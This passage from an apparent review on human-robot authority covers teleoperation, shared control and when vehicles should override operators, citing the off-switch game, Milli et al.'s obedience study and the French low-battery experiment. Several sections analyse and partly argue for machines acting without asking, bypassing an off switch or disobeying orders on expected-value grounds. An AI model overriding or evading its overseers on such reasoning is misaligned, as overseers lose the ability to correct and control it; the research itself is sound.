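The vehicle could also warn the operator and let the operator decide. *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) compares warnings with automatic action in cars with a driver on board. In one case, the car ahead brakes hard and the driver does nothing. To help, the system must detect both the danger and the driver's failure to react. A warning also requires the driver to respond in time. If the probabilities of these three events are 0.95, 0.99 and 0.7, automatic braking prevents 94 per cent of the accidents and a warning prevents 66 per cent. A remote operator would probably have a less than 0.7 chance of responding in time, because the warning arrives late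 and the operator's command takes time to travel back.

The risk of false alarms is a reason to warn the operator rather than act automatically. A needless beep is annoying, but needless emergency braking may cause the car behind to hit the vehicle. The system can reduce false alarms by waiting for more data, but this makes warnings less effective to a greater degree than automatic action, because it leaves the operator less time to react.

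Inagaki and Sheridan also describe "soft protection", in which the steering wheel stiffens against a dangerous lane change but the driver can overpower it. With "hard protection", the car ignores the steering for a while. Hard protection prevents more accidents, but if the system is wrong, it blocks a safe lane change. In simulator experiments they report, drivers readily accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake. They were less willing to accept a block on a lane change they wanted to make, even though the simulated system never made a mistake.

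Soft protection also has the advantage of letting the operator insist. Suppose that after a specific warning, an operator with a clear view would repeat the order in 5 per cent of the hazardous cases and 80 per cent of the safe ones. If the operator repeats the order, the chance of a real hazard falls to about 2 per cent, and a crash would have to be 41 times as bad as a needless override to justify overruling the operator. An order that the operator repeats after a warning therefore deserves more weight than the original order, provided the operator understood the warning.

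### Asking first

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that is trying to help a human but is uncertain whether a particular action would help. The robot can act at once, bypassing the human's off switch; ask the human and wait; or switch itself off. The same analysis applies to an unmanned vehicle if the action is overriding the operator and the third option is deciding not to override.

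Suppose the French robot's software is evaluating whether to drive home. The probability that the battery is too low to continue is 0.6, and in that case going home is worth +10. The probability that the robot has enough charge to finish is 0.4, and in that case leaving spoils a valuable reading and is worth −20.

| Option | Average value |
|---|---|
| Drive home without asking | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 |
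| Stop considering it and stay | 0 |
| Ask an operator who never errs | 0.6 × 10 = 6 |
| Ask an operator who errs with probability ε | 6 × (1 − ε) − 8 × ε = 6 − 14ε |

Asking the operator is the robot's best option if the operator errs less than about 43 per cent of the time. The answer is valuable because it separates the good cases from the bad ones, which the robot cannot do alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that asking a perfectly rational human is never worse than the alternatives.

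The result changes if the robot is more certain. With probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, driving home without asking is worth 8.5 on average and asking is worth 9.5 − 10.5ε, so asking is better only if ε is below about 0.095. An operator who is wrong one time in ten is therefore well worth asking in the first case but not in the second. The paper's example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the passenger's judgement is poor, so it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

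But the 0.95 is the robot's own estimate. If the true probability is 0.6, the robot will leave without asking, expecting an average of 8.5 but getting −2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident machine will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. Their calculations of human error assumed particular probability distributions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops this assumption and shows that the robot's best choice depends on only five statistics, for any beliefs and any pattern of human error.

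The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, a software assistant has code for deleting a user's files. Only the assistant knows whether the code is the old or new type, and only the user knows whether the computer runs the old or new operating system. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

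| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, a user with the old system should refuse, because running the code is worth −1 on average, and a user with the new system should agree, because it is worth +2. The average over all four combinations of code and system is 1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the user can infer from being asked that the code is new. Users with the old system then refuse and the others agree, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The machine therefore sometimes acts without asking under the best plan, even though the human is perfectly rational.

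Garber and colleagues also proved that if one side has all the information the other has, it can safely make the decision alone. But a remotely operated vehicle and its operator usually each have information the other lacks. In Trautman's hallway example, the robot had the exact positions of the people waiting, but only the operator had heard that the lift was coming. The operator could safely decide alone if the vehicle passed on everything it had observed, but there is seldom time for that.

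The delay caused by asking is a serious general problem, and both versions of the game ignore it. Suppose a robotaxi travelling at 15 m/s detects a shape on the road and asks a remote assistant about it, and the assistant takes four seconds to answer. The car covers 60 m while it waits and needs another 22.5 m to stop if it brakes at 5 m/s², so it must ask at least 82.5 m before the shape. If it slows down at 2 m/s² while it waits, it needs only about 49 m. A mild override, such as slowing down, can therefore give the vehicle enough time to consult the human about a stronger one.

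The operator's answer may also be wrong for the same reason as the vehicle's estimate. In the battery example, asking is worth 3.2 if the operator errs 20 per cent of the time at random. But suppose the operator sees the same gauge as the vehicle, and it shows too little charge. The operator might then approve every necessary trip home and half of the needless ones. The overall error rate is still 20 per cent, but asking is now worth only 2. Operators can also make mistakes when the vehicle is right to be cautious. In Austin, a remote assistant's mistaken answer led a robotaxi to pass a stopped school bus.

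### Learning from imperfect orders

The off-switch game covers one decision, while *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a long series of orders from a human who sometimes makes mistakes. The robot treats each order as evidence of what the human wants and takes the action that best fits its estimate, even if that action differs from the latest order.

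They proved that if the robot has the right model and makes the best use of the evidence, it does at least as well on average as a robot that always obeys. It does better whenever the human is not perfectly rational. The robot must sometimes disobey to do better, because a robot that always obeys can never improve on its orders. In their simulations, the robot obeyed less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were already the best choice. The robot had more room to improve on the orders of more erratic humans, but it learned from them more slowly.

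The result depends heavily on the robot's model of what people care about. Suppose a delivery robot's model includes travel time and battery use but not noise. The operator sends it on a longer route to avoid passing a hospital at night. If the model favors routes that take less time and use less battery, no weighting of the two makes the detour the best choice. The robot will treat the order as a mistake and drive past the hospital.

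Milli and colleagues found that robots missing features like this obeyed less than they should have, and sometimes did worse than robots that always obeyed. Extra, irrelevant features did much less harm. Robots with these features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than robots that always obeyed. A designer who is unsure whether noise matters is therefore better off including it as a feature.

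They also tested a way for the robot to detect that its model is missing features. With one common method of estimating preferences, the robot should agree with nearly every first order, since it has no earlier evidence against that order. So the robot obeys its first ten orders and checks how often its model, given each order alone, would have led to the same action. If the actions often differ, the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this improved results when features were missing and did not worsen them when the model was complete.

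These simulated humans made random mistakes, which tend to cancel out over many orders, but a remote operator's mistakes may all go the same way. An operator with delayed video might turn late at every corner, and a robot that learned from those orders could conclude that the operator likes to pass close to walls. Milli and colleagues recommend that robots eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that designers make them err on the side of obedience for now. That advice is sound when the question is what the operator wants, but weaker when there is a hazard the operator cannot see, because the order then carries no information about it.

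### Who is entitled to decide?

A vehicle may not be entitled to override its operator even if doing so has the higher expected value. In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that showing an AI system to be beneficial is not enough to justify giving it power over people in high-stakes settings. The system must also exercise that power legitimately and with proper authority. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), he argues that this requires explanations of how decisions were made and on what evidence. He also considers the objection that most patients would choose a treatment that works better over one that doctors can explain better. The same objection could apply to emergency braking, but it is less convincing when a vehicle refuses an order and stands still, because there is time to give a reason.

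*Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) describes two ways an AI system's help can become unjustified paternalism: the system may misjudge what the person values, or it may override a well-informed choice. By this standard, the robot was correcting an oversight if the French operator had not noticed the battery icon, but it was overriding an informed decision if the operator had noticed and judged the reading worth losing the robot for. The objection is weaker for a remote operator than for a patient, however, because the operator is usually putting other people's safety or property at risk.

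Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, propose rules for when a user may force a machine to comply after it has refused:

| Reason for the refusal | May the user force compliance? |
|---|---|
| The task is impossible | No |
| Danger to the user | Yes |
| Danger to the surroundings, including other people | No |
| Danger to the machine | In an emergency |
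| The order is illegal, unethical or antisocial | Yes |
| The machine has more important or efficient things to do | In an emergency |

The machine has to give its reasons, and a user who insists has to show they have the authority to do so and accept liability. The argument for the second and third rows is based on consent, since users can accept a risk to themselves but not one to a nearby worker.

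A remote operator is rarely in danger from the vehicle, so most safety refusals by unmanned vehicles would concern danger to others or to the machine. Refusals on behalf of others would be final, but given the base rates above, only 28 or 8 per cent of alarms would be real, so most of these refusals would be mistakes. It would help to distinguish an operator who accepts the risk to a pedestrian, which is not the operator's decision to make, from one who says that the supposed pedestrian is a shadow. The second operator is disputing a fact, and the consent argument gives no reason to ignore that.

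### Overrides the operator can undo

The harm done by a needless override depends largely on whether the operator can reverse it. Suppose a drone's alarm signals a collision that would do 100 units of harm. Hovering for ten seconds does 1 unit of harm, so the ratio of collision harm to override harm is 100. This is well above the 11.6 required to overrule an operator with a clear view, so the pause is worthwhile even in that case. Ditching the drone in a lake does 50 units of harm, which gives a ratio of 2. That is too low even if the operator cannot see the hazard.

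A pause also gives the vehicle time to collect more evidence. If the ground robot stops after its alarm and scans again from another angle, a second alarm raises the chance of a real hazard from 28 to 88 per cent, assuming errors in the two scans are independent. Tall grass may look solid from both angles, so the true figure is probably lower. The operator can use the same few seconds to look at the object and answer. An irreversible override, such as ditching or driving off the road, should therefore require much stronger evidence than a pause, unless waiting would make a crash unavoidable.

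But stopping is not always safe, and its effects are not always reversible. On 31 March 2026, more than a hundred robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in the streets of Wuhan. Gioino (2026) reported that some were on overpasses and elevated roads, with passengers trapped for up to two hours. According to The Republic, some people were afraid to get out because their car had stopped in the middle lane of a ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. Police reported no injuries, but *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) described videos of other vehicles rear-ending stopped cars. Caixin Global (2026) reported that a suspected system failure had triggered safety stops. A car that refused a remote human's order to move on and stopped in the same lane would create the same danger, although the Wuhan cars were not overriding an operator.

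A stationary car can also harm people who are nowhere near it. Leong (2026), in *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances*, reported that US regulators were pressing companies to stop their driverless cars from blocking emergency services. If an operator orders a stopped car to clear the road for an ambulance and the car's software rejects the order as a precaution, a patient's treatment may be delayed by several minutes.

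Continuing can be just as bad. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reported that the state had barred the robotaxi company Waymo from its freeways on 11 November, after three of its cars entered an active construction closure and another tried to pass police officers who were slowing the traffic. A car that enters a closed lane at freeway speed may be unable to stop or continue safely. It should start slowing down and ask for help before it reaches the closure.

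## What happens when operator and vehicle want different things?

An authority conflict occurs when the operator and the vehicle pursue incompatible goals and both can act. Dehais and colleagues designed the French battery experiment to cause such a conflict and recorded the operators' eye movements and heart rates while it lasted.

### A fight over a robot with a low battery

The thirteen participants, French defence staff who had operated robots before, sat in a closed room with no view of the ground where the robot drove. In a 20-minute training session, they learned to handle the robot and to deal with four hazards: a low battery, a communication breakdown, a loss of GPS and a failed ultrasound sensor. The experimenters explained how each hazard would appear on the screen, what the robot would do and how the operator should respond. If the battery was low, the operator should let the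 robot go. Everyone practised each hazard once, and the experimenters then checked that they had understood.

The mission took about four minutes. When the low-battery event came, nine of the thirteen operators carried on trying to read the target. The robot rolled away whenever they released the joystick, so they kept retaking control and steering it back towards the target. They had 50 seconds to work out what was happening. Afterwards, all nine said the robot had surprised them and they had not noticed the battery warning or the other changes on the screen. The other four noticed the warning quickly and let the robot leave.

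The recordings support these accounts:

| During the conflict | Nine who fought the robot | Four who let it go |
|---|---|---|
| Looked at the battery display | None | All |
| Share of viewing time spent on the video | 95% | 82% |
| Areas of the screen looked at, on average | 3.1 | 7.8 |
| Heart rate above resting level, in beats per minute | 16.8 | 3.2 |

Dehais and colleagues call the nine operators' behaviour perseveration, which means continuing an activity after it has stopped being useful. In their view, the conflict caused stress, which narrowed the operators' attention to the video. They also suggest that the operators were strongly committed to the reading because it mattered so much to the mission, and that people with competing goals often miss the first unexpected thing an automated system does.

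The experiment is weak evidence that the conflict itself narrowed anyone's attention. It had no control condition in which operators did the same reading without a low-battery event. The nine operators' heart rates and the time they spent on the video were already rising before the event, as they went from watching the robot to driving it. Both might have kept rising without the event.

The comparison between the two groups has a different problem, because the experimenters grouped people by how they had reacted. Someone who notices a battery warning must have looked away from the video, so the grouping itself creates part of the difference in where people looked. The four who let the robot go had also looked at more of the screen from the start of the mission, and their heart rates were lower before the event. Narrow attention may therefore have caused the conflict rather than resulted from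 it. Dehais and colleagues did no statistical tests on the group of four because it was too small, and they acknowledge that chance may have contributed to the main result. Nine of the thirteen operators fought the robot, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 40 to 90 per cent for the share of operators who would do so.

Even the low end of that range is high for people who had practised this event shortly before. A designer can't assume that a trained operator will notice an orange icon and a flashing word during a demanding task.

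### Losing track of the mode

Researchers who study cockpits call this kind of event an automation surprise, in which the autopilot does something the crew did not expect. A common cause is mode confusion, in which the crew believes the automation is in one mode when it is in another. Tessier and Dehais (2012), in *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, give the example of an autopilot that has disconnected without the crew noticing. Nobody is then flying the aircraft, because the crew believes the autopilot is still flying it.

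The French robot's controls made its change of mode easy to miss. The joystick steered the robot both before and after the low-battery event, so an operator who tested the controls would have found them working. The robot behaved differently only when the operator let go. In manual mode it should have stayed where it was, but after the event it drove off, which could easily look like a fault. The mode display would have shown the change, but an operator who suspects a fault while trying to read a sign has a reason to keep watching the video instead.

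Tessier and Dehais describe a vicious circle in which an unexpected change of plan causes a conflict, the operator concentrates on winning it and misses the information that would explain it, and the operator then understands the situation less well. They cite a report by France's air accident investigators that attributes more than 40 per cent of casualties in light-aircraft crashes to this narrowing of attention, known as attentional tunnelling.

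### Who can take control from whom?

The same French researchers tried to describe authority conflicts precisely enough for software to detect them. *Adaptive Autonomy for a Human-Robot Architecture* (Mercier, Tessier and Dehais, 2008) treats everything a mission needs as a resource, including energy, information, permissions and the tasks themselves. For each resource, the software records when it is available, what it consumes and produces, and who or what created it. The software then compares the expected result of each task with the actual one. It treats a mismatch as a conflict and uses the records to identify the source.

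Suppose the plan reserves a robot's steering for the operator from 10:05 to 10:07, but at 10:06 a battery procedure needs the steering for a trip home. The software can detect that two tasks, one created by the operator and one by the robot, need the same resource at the same time, without deciding which task should take priority.

Mercier and colleagues classify conflicts by what disrupts the plan and whose plan it disrupts. The main categories for the operator and the vehicle are:

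| Source of the disruption | Effect on the operator | Effect on the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The operator's own orders contradict each other | An order takes priority over the vehicle's plan |
| Vehicle | The vehicle's action takes priority over the operator's | The vehicle fails |
| Outside world | Events defeat the operator's action | Events defeat the vehicle's plan or action |
| Procedures | The rules change while the operator is following them | The rules change while the vehicle is following them |

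The table covers the operator's disruptions as well as the vehicle's overrides, so the human counts as one more possible source of trouble. Mercier and colleagues criticise earlier work for having machines accept an operator's commands without evaluating them.

Tessier and Dehais add a measure of how strongly each party controls a resource. Access lets a party use the resource to pursue a goal. Pre-emptability lets it take the resource from the other party whenever it needs to. A control guarantee also lets it keep the resource, because the other party cannot take it back. Whenever one party gains authority, the other loses some.

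Applied to the steering of a robot with a low battery, the main combinations work like this:

| Operator's authority | Robot's authority | What happens when the battery runs low |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Access | The robot has to wait until the operator releases the steering |
| Pre-emptability | Access | The robot has to wait, and the operator can take the steering back later |
| Pre-emptability | Pre-emptability | Each can keep taking the steering from the other |
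| None | Control guarantee | The robot drives home and the joystick does nothing |

Tessier and Dehais put the French experiment in the third row. This placement slightly overstates the robot's authority, because the robot drove off only after the operator had released the joystick.

The model predicts a possible tug-of-war from the design alone. Choosing a better design is harder. Guaranteeing the robot control would end the tug-of-war, but it would also lock out an operator who knows that the battery gauge is faulty. Tessier and Dehais propose moving authority between the two as the situation changes, which requires software that can detect when the operator has lost track of what is happening.

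Their prototype calculates an alert level for tunnelling from five measurements: the share of time spent on the video, the number of screen areas viewed, the number of shifts between them, heart rate and the variation in heart rate. They report results for one operator who fought the robot and one who understood the conflict. For both, the alert level reached its maximum during manual driving, before the battery event. It stayed there for the first operator and fell to its minimum for the second about ten seconds after the conflict had ended. The two operators therefore had the same reading during the conflict, when the software would have to choose whom to trust.

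### Letting only the operator switch

This kind of struggle can't happen if only one side may change who is in control. Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues (2016) tested such an arrangement at the University of Birmingham in *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework*. Twenty-four people guided a simulated wheeled robot through an 11 by 13.5 metre maze and back, and 23 produced usable data. Each person used three modes, in an order that varied between participants. In one mode they drove with a joystick, in another they clicked a point on a map and the robot drove itself there, and in the third they could switch between the two by pressing a button.

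The experimenters made both the robot and the human perform badly at times. In one part of the maze, they added noise to the robot's laser scanner, which made it worse at locating itself and avoiding obstacles. In another, they gave the operator ten cards, each showing two three-dimensional shapes, and asked whether the shapes were identical or mirror images. Operators had to prioritize the cards over driving.

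| Average per run | Joystick only | Robot drives itself | Operator can switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 430 s | 484 s | 414 s |
| Collisions | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Time plus 10 s for each collision | 454 s | 490 s | 419 s |

Operators were 4 per cent faster when they could switch than with the joystick alone, and they had about a quarter as many collisions. Most of the joystick collisions happened when people tried to drive and do the cards at the same time. With the button, they could let the robot drive during the cards and take over again when the scanner became noisy.

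The participants had trained with both kinds of problem and knew they were coming. An operator has to notice a problem before pressing a button to solve it, and the nine French operators did not notice theirs. An operator also cannot use the button after losing the connection.

### Letting either side switch

Chiou and colleagues therefore wrote software that could change the mode as well, which made the arrangement mixed-initiative. A route planner with an idealised map continually calculates how fast the robot should be moving towards its destination. The software subtracts the robot's actual speed to get a shortfall e, and then smooths it over time:

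E_new = 0.06 × e + 0.94 × E_old

The first version switched modes whenever E exceeded 0.07 m/s. When the robot has stopped, e is 0.1 m/s, so E crosses the threshold after 20 updates if it starts at zero. The researchers chose these values by replaying the 2016 runs and looking for settings that best reproduced the operators' own switches.

This version switched far too often in a pilot test. The researchers replaced the fixed threshold with graded categories of error and prevented the software from switching while the robot was reversing, because whoever was driving was probably backing out of trouble. Apart from that, the software had no information about why the robot was making slow progress. Its calculation was the same whether the operator had turned away to talk to a colleague or stopped to read a hazard sign.

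In the first full test, sixteen participants from the 2016 study returned after seven months to drive the same simulated maze. They finished in 374 seconds on average when either they or the software could switch, compared with 419 seconds in their earlier runs, when only they could. But they had all done the operator-only runs first, so they had more practice when they used the new system. The software also made only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches per run on average, and it made none for four participants.

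Chiou, Talha and Stolkin (2023) made a fairer comparison in *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems*. Ten people used operator-only switching, ten others used mixed initiative, and everyone drove the same simulated search mission five times. Times fell from 291 seconds to 280 with operator-only switching and from just under 292 to 282 with mixed initiative. Times in the fifth run varied so little between people that an advantage of about 10 per cent, like the earlier one, would have been obvious. The researchers concluded that practice explained part of the earlier result.

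Conflicts over control appeared when Chiou and colleagues moved to a real robot. Twelve people controlled it from another room, searching a corridor and offices in a university building for victims and hazard signs. A toy meerkat stood for a living victim and a teddy bear for a dead one. A box missing from the robot's map narrowed one doorway, shiny surfaces disturbed the laser scanner, and the Wi-Fi was weak in one office.

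| Average per run | Joystick only | Operator can switch | Either can switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 366 s | 328 s | 350 s |
| Switches between modes | None | 9.1 | 15.1 |
| Switches made by the software | None | None | 3.4 |

Operator-only switching was clearly faster than the joystick alone. Mixed-initiative times fell in between and did not differ significantly from either. Subtracting the software's 3.4 switches per run under mixed initiative leaves 11.7 made by the operators, 2.6 more than when only they could switch. One would expect this increase if they were undoing some of the software's decisions.

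Chiou and colleagues saw operators and software repeatedly override each other. Some operators drove closer to a hazard sign to make out the letters, while others were still getting through the narrow doorway. The software treated the lack of progress as poor driving and switched to autonomy, and the operators switched back to finish what they were doing. The software had to wait a couple of seconds after each change of mode before it could switch again, but this pause was too short to prevent the conflict. Many participants said they generally trusted the system but found it intrusive at times, and some thought it was unnecessary because the button was easy enough to use.

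Runs in which the software switched more often took longer (correlation of 0.68). Conflicts with the software may have slowed people down, or the software may have stepped in more often for people who were already slow. The researchers did not count conflicts directly in this experiment, so its data cannot show which explanation is right.

The Birmingham operators had a different problem from the nine in France. Their system signalled each switch with a spoken message, an on-screen notice and the sound of an aircraft's engine-failure alarm. The operators knew the mode had changed, and they changed it back because the software had misjudged what they were doing. A louder alarm, which might have helped in France, would only have interrupted them when they were already doing the right thing.

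### Working out what the operator is doing

*A Bayesian-Based Approach to Human Operator Intent Recognition* (2021) attributes most struggles for control to operators having no explicit way to communicate their intentions. It describes software that estimates the operator's destination from the robot's direction and its distance from each possible goal. Operators can also tell the software what they intend to do.

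Panagopoulos combined this kind of estimate with webcam data on which way the operator's head was facing. If the operator was driving but looked away while the robot was moving, the software took over. If the operator was watching the screen and seemed to be exploring a place of interest, the software left them in control, even if the robot was making little progress. Thirteen people tried both this system and the earlier Birmingham switcher in a simulated disaster site.

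| Average per run | Earlier switcher | With attention and intent |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts counted by the experimenters | 9.9 | 4.8 |
| Conflicts reported by the operator | 9.0 | 3.9 |
| All changes of mode | 28.2 | 16.4 |
| Collisions | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Time | 283 s | 272 s |

The two counts of conflicts agree well, and both fell by about half. The difference in time was not statistically significant. The paper reports a significant drop in collisions but gives the p-value as 0.23, probably a misprint for 0.023, which matches the test statistic. Participants blamed most of their collisions on the struggle for control, which is consistent with the operator and vehicle repeatedly taking over from each other in a narrow space. The participants came from a university, and trained rescue operators might react differently.

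This remedy would not have helped the French robot. Its operators were looking at the screen and busy with a target, so the software would have left them in control while the battery ran down. A webcam that tracks head direction can detect an operator who has looked away, but not one who is looking at the wrong part of the screen. The system ranks its rules by how critical they are, so designers could place a battery rule above the rule about exploring. But that would bring back the original override, and designers would still have to make the operator understand it.

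Another approach requires both sides to agree before control changes hands. Panagopoulos mentions an earlier scheme in which the side that did not propose the change must consent to it, and *Negotiating Control* (2024) proposes a software module through which the operator and the robot negotiate the level of autonomy during a mission. In the French model's terms, neither side can then pre-empt the other. This stops them from repeatedly taking control back from each other, but it depends on the operator noticing the robot's request. The French operators would probably have missed it, and the robot would have kept waiting. If the robot may act when no answer comes within a set time, it can again override the operator.

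Shared control needs no switching. *Sharing but Not Caring* (2025) compared it with operator-only switching on a simulated telepresence robot, which lets a person look and move around a distant place, and found similar outcomes. Shared control involves the same uncertainty about the operator's goal, which researchers are still trying to reduce. *A Shared Control Framework for Mobile Robots with Planning-Level Intention Prediction* (2025) describes a real robot that predicts where its operator wants to go and replans its route to match. *GUIDER 2.0* (2026) uses simulated and recorded operator data to study intent prediction for robots that both drive and handle objects.

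Experiments on these conflicts are hard to compare because each operator's driving changes what the robot does next. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) avoids this in a simulated tunnel search by showing everyone the same recorded robot behaviour until they intervene. The researchers can then measure how long after a planned failure each person steps in. A new version of the battery experiment could use this method for the minutes before the operator takes the joystick. Giving half the operators no low-battery event would also provide the control group that the 2012 experiment lacked.

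## Does adaptive or shared control make the operator's work easier?

The French robot drove off when its operator was busiest. Designers of adaptive autonomy usually want a machine that instead takes over some of the work when the operator has too much, and hands it back when the workload falls. To do this, the machine must be able to detect when the operator needs help.

### When should the machine step in?

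Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, describe four kinds of trigger for adaptive automation: events in the mission, the operator's measured performance, bodily signs, and a model's prediction that the operator will struggle. A system can also combine them.

The simplest trigger is a mission event, such as the French robot's low battery. Designers have to foresee every event that matters, and the trigger doesn't depend on how the operator is coping. The battery rule was the same for operators who understood the warning and those who missed it.

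With a performance trigger, the software tracks the operator's score on a task and adds help when the score drops. This adjusts to the individual, but it is slow and somewhat unreliable. Suppose the software gives an operator four chances to notice a change on a map, and steps in if the operator catches fewer than two. Someone who notices only 30 per cent of changes still has a 35 per cent chance of passing and getting no help, while someone who notices 60 per cent has an 18 per cent chance of failing. A longer test would be more accurate, but the operator would wait longer for help. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo put the lag of such measures at tens of seconds to many minutes. They also warn that the test may add to the work of an operator who is already overloaded.

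It is also hard to set the threshold at which the system should help. In the pilot study *Characterization of Assistive Robot Arm Teleoperation* (2020), twenty people, eight of them with spinal cord injuries, steered a robot arm. The researchers found several measures that vary with how hard people find the task and that a computer can calculate during use. But the measures differed between the injured and uninjured groups and depended on the control device. A threshold that suits one person using a joystick could therefore give another person far too much help, or none.

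Bodily signs such as heart rate respond faster. As of 2007, however, nobody had reliably shown that the sensors would survive rough field use, and a fast heart rate doesn't show what caused it. The French researchers' prototype gave the same alert level for an operator who understood the conflict as for one who did not. A model of the operator needs no sensors because it predicts from the task when people in general will be overloaded, but it therefore makes the same prediction for every operator.

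The timing of automation can affect how much strain the operator is under. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe a 1997 experiment with military air traffic controllers, who had software that worked out descent paths for aircraft. Judging by their pupils and heart rates, the controllers were under less strain when the software came on only in heavy traffic than when it ran all the time. Traffic is an unusually convenient trigger, though, because a computer can count aircraft and more aircraft mean more work.

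### Supervising a drone and a ground vehicle

*Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) tested a performance trigger with unmanned vehicles. Sixteen young adults each ran twelve five-minute simulated reconnaissance missions. They had to identify twenty targets found by a drone, help a ground vehicle each time it stopped (seven times per mission), and listen for their own call sign on the radio. An icon on their map occasionally jumped to a new position, and they were supposed to press the space bar if they noticed.

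A program helped the operator by identifying the drone's targets. In some missions it never came on. In others it came on halfway through for everyone, which the researchers call static automation. In the adaptive missions, the software switched the program on halfway through only if the operator had noticed fewer than 50 per cent of the first four icon jumps.

| After half-time, except for the workload rating | No aid | Aid for everyone | Aid only after a low score |
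|---|---|---|---|
| Icon jumps noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Time to acknowledge a call sign | 1.51 s | 1.48 s | 1.27 s |
| Workload over the mission, rated from 0 to 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

The program took over one task and clearly helped the operators do better at the others, but it made no difference to how quickly they dealt with the ground vehicle's stops. Guessing on the yes-or-no questions would have given about 50 per cent correct. Operators without the program probably left many of them unanswered.

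The adaptive missions also beat the static ones on everything in the table except the questions, where the difference was not statistically significant. Parasuraman and colleagues credit this to giving help only to those who need it, but that can explain less than half of the improvement in noticing icon jumps. Each person ran four adaptive missions, for a total of 64 across the group, and the aid came on in 60 of them, at the same point as in the static missions. The two arrangements therefore differed in only four missions. Even if the operators in those four had gone from noticing no icon jumps to noticing all of them, the average would have risen by about 6 percentage points, and the actual gap is 15. Perhaps people tried harder when they believed the system was responding to them, but the experiment cannot show that. It is good evidence that taking a task away from a busy supervisor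 helps, and much weaker evidence that adaptive timing adds anything.

In a preliminary experiment by the same researchers, which used no automation, the ground vehicle's status bar flashed when the vehicle stopped. Operators noticed only 13 per cent of the icon jumps that happened during a stop, compared with 35 per cent of those that happened while they were busy with the drone. The flash may have drawn their eyes away from the map, or dealing with the stop may have taken more attention. Either way, a vehicle that signals an override with a flashing light could cause its operator to miss something else.

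### Sharing a single movement

A target-recognition program does a whole task for the operator, while shared control leaves the operator doing the task but with less control over it, in return for help.

Blending tends to help late, because its software waits until it is confident about the operator's goal. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) presents a method that starts helping at once. The software keeps a probability p(g) for every goal g the operator might have. For each goal it also calculates Q_g, the cost of reaching that goal if the robot now makes the movement a. It then looks for the movement with the lowest average cost,

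Q(a) = Σ p(g) · Q_g(a),

and adds this movement to the operator's own. The term "hindsight" refers to a simplification: the software calculates as if it were about to learn the true goal a moment later. It therefore never makes a movement just to find out what the operator wants.

Suppose two doors are 10 m ahead of a robot, one 3 m to the left and one 3 m to the right, and the software assigns each the same probability of being the operator's goal. If the penalty for being away from a door grows in proportion to distance, the pull towards each door has a forward part of 0.96 and a sideways part of 0.29. The sideways parts cancel out, and the robot helps the operator straight ahead at nearly full strength. If the operator then edges to the right and the probability of the right-hand door rises to 0.8, the sideways pull becomes 0.8 × 0.29 − 0.2 × 0.29, or about 0.17 to the right. The robot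 helps with the movement that the possible goals share and leaves the choice between them to the operator. In this simple form the penalties ignore obstacles, so a pillar midway between the doors would cause the same problem as it does for blending.

The researchers compared this method with blending in two experiments with robot arms. In the first, ten people with experience in robotics used two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. They were faster with the new method and moved the joysticks less. They also felt less in control and tended to prefer blending, although with so few people the preference was not statistically significant. One participant became quicker with the new method but still disliked "feeling it has a mind of its own".

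Recordings of their joystick movements help explain this. Some who liked the new method let the robot do most of the moving and only nudged it towards the right object. People who preferred blending often pushed against the new method's help. One of them still finished sooner with it than with blending, so the attempt would have looked like a success if judged by completion time alone.

The second experiment used a harder task. Participants had to line up a fork held by a robot arm above one of three bites of food. Their joystick controlled only two directions of movement at a time, and they had to press a button to switch to another pair. The researchers analysed results from 22 people, none of them disabled, who tried four arrangements: steering alone, blending, the hindsight method, and a robot that chose a bite and did the whole task itself.

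More automation generally reduced time and joystick movement, but blending was no faster than steering alone. Blending gave no help 69 per cent of the time because its estimate of the goal was too uncertain, and the hardest part, turning the fork to point downwards, came at the beginning. The hindsight method could turn the fork immediately because all three bites required it. With this method, eight of the 22 people never had to press the switching button. It also produced more successful bites than either blending or steering alone.

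Participants felt less in control with each step towards full automation, but this time they ranked the hindsight method above blending. This may be because people are more willing to give up control when a task is tedious, though the two experiments also used different people and robots. On average, participants ranked steering alone above full automation, even though full automation was the fastest of the four methods, but the difference in ranking was not statistically significant. Several complained that they could not choose their food, and one said that full automation "made me feel inadequate".

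### Arms for people with spinal cord injuries

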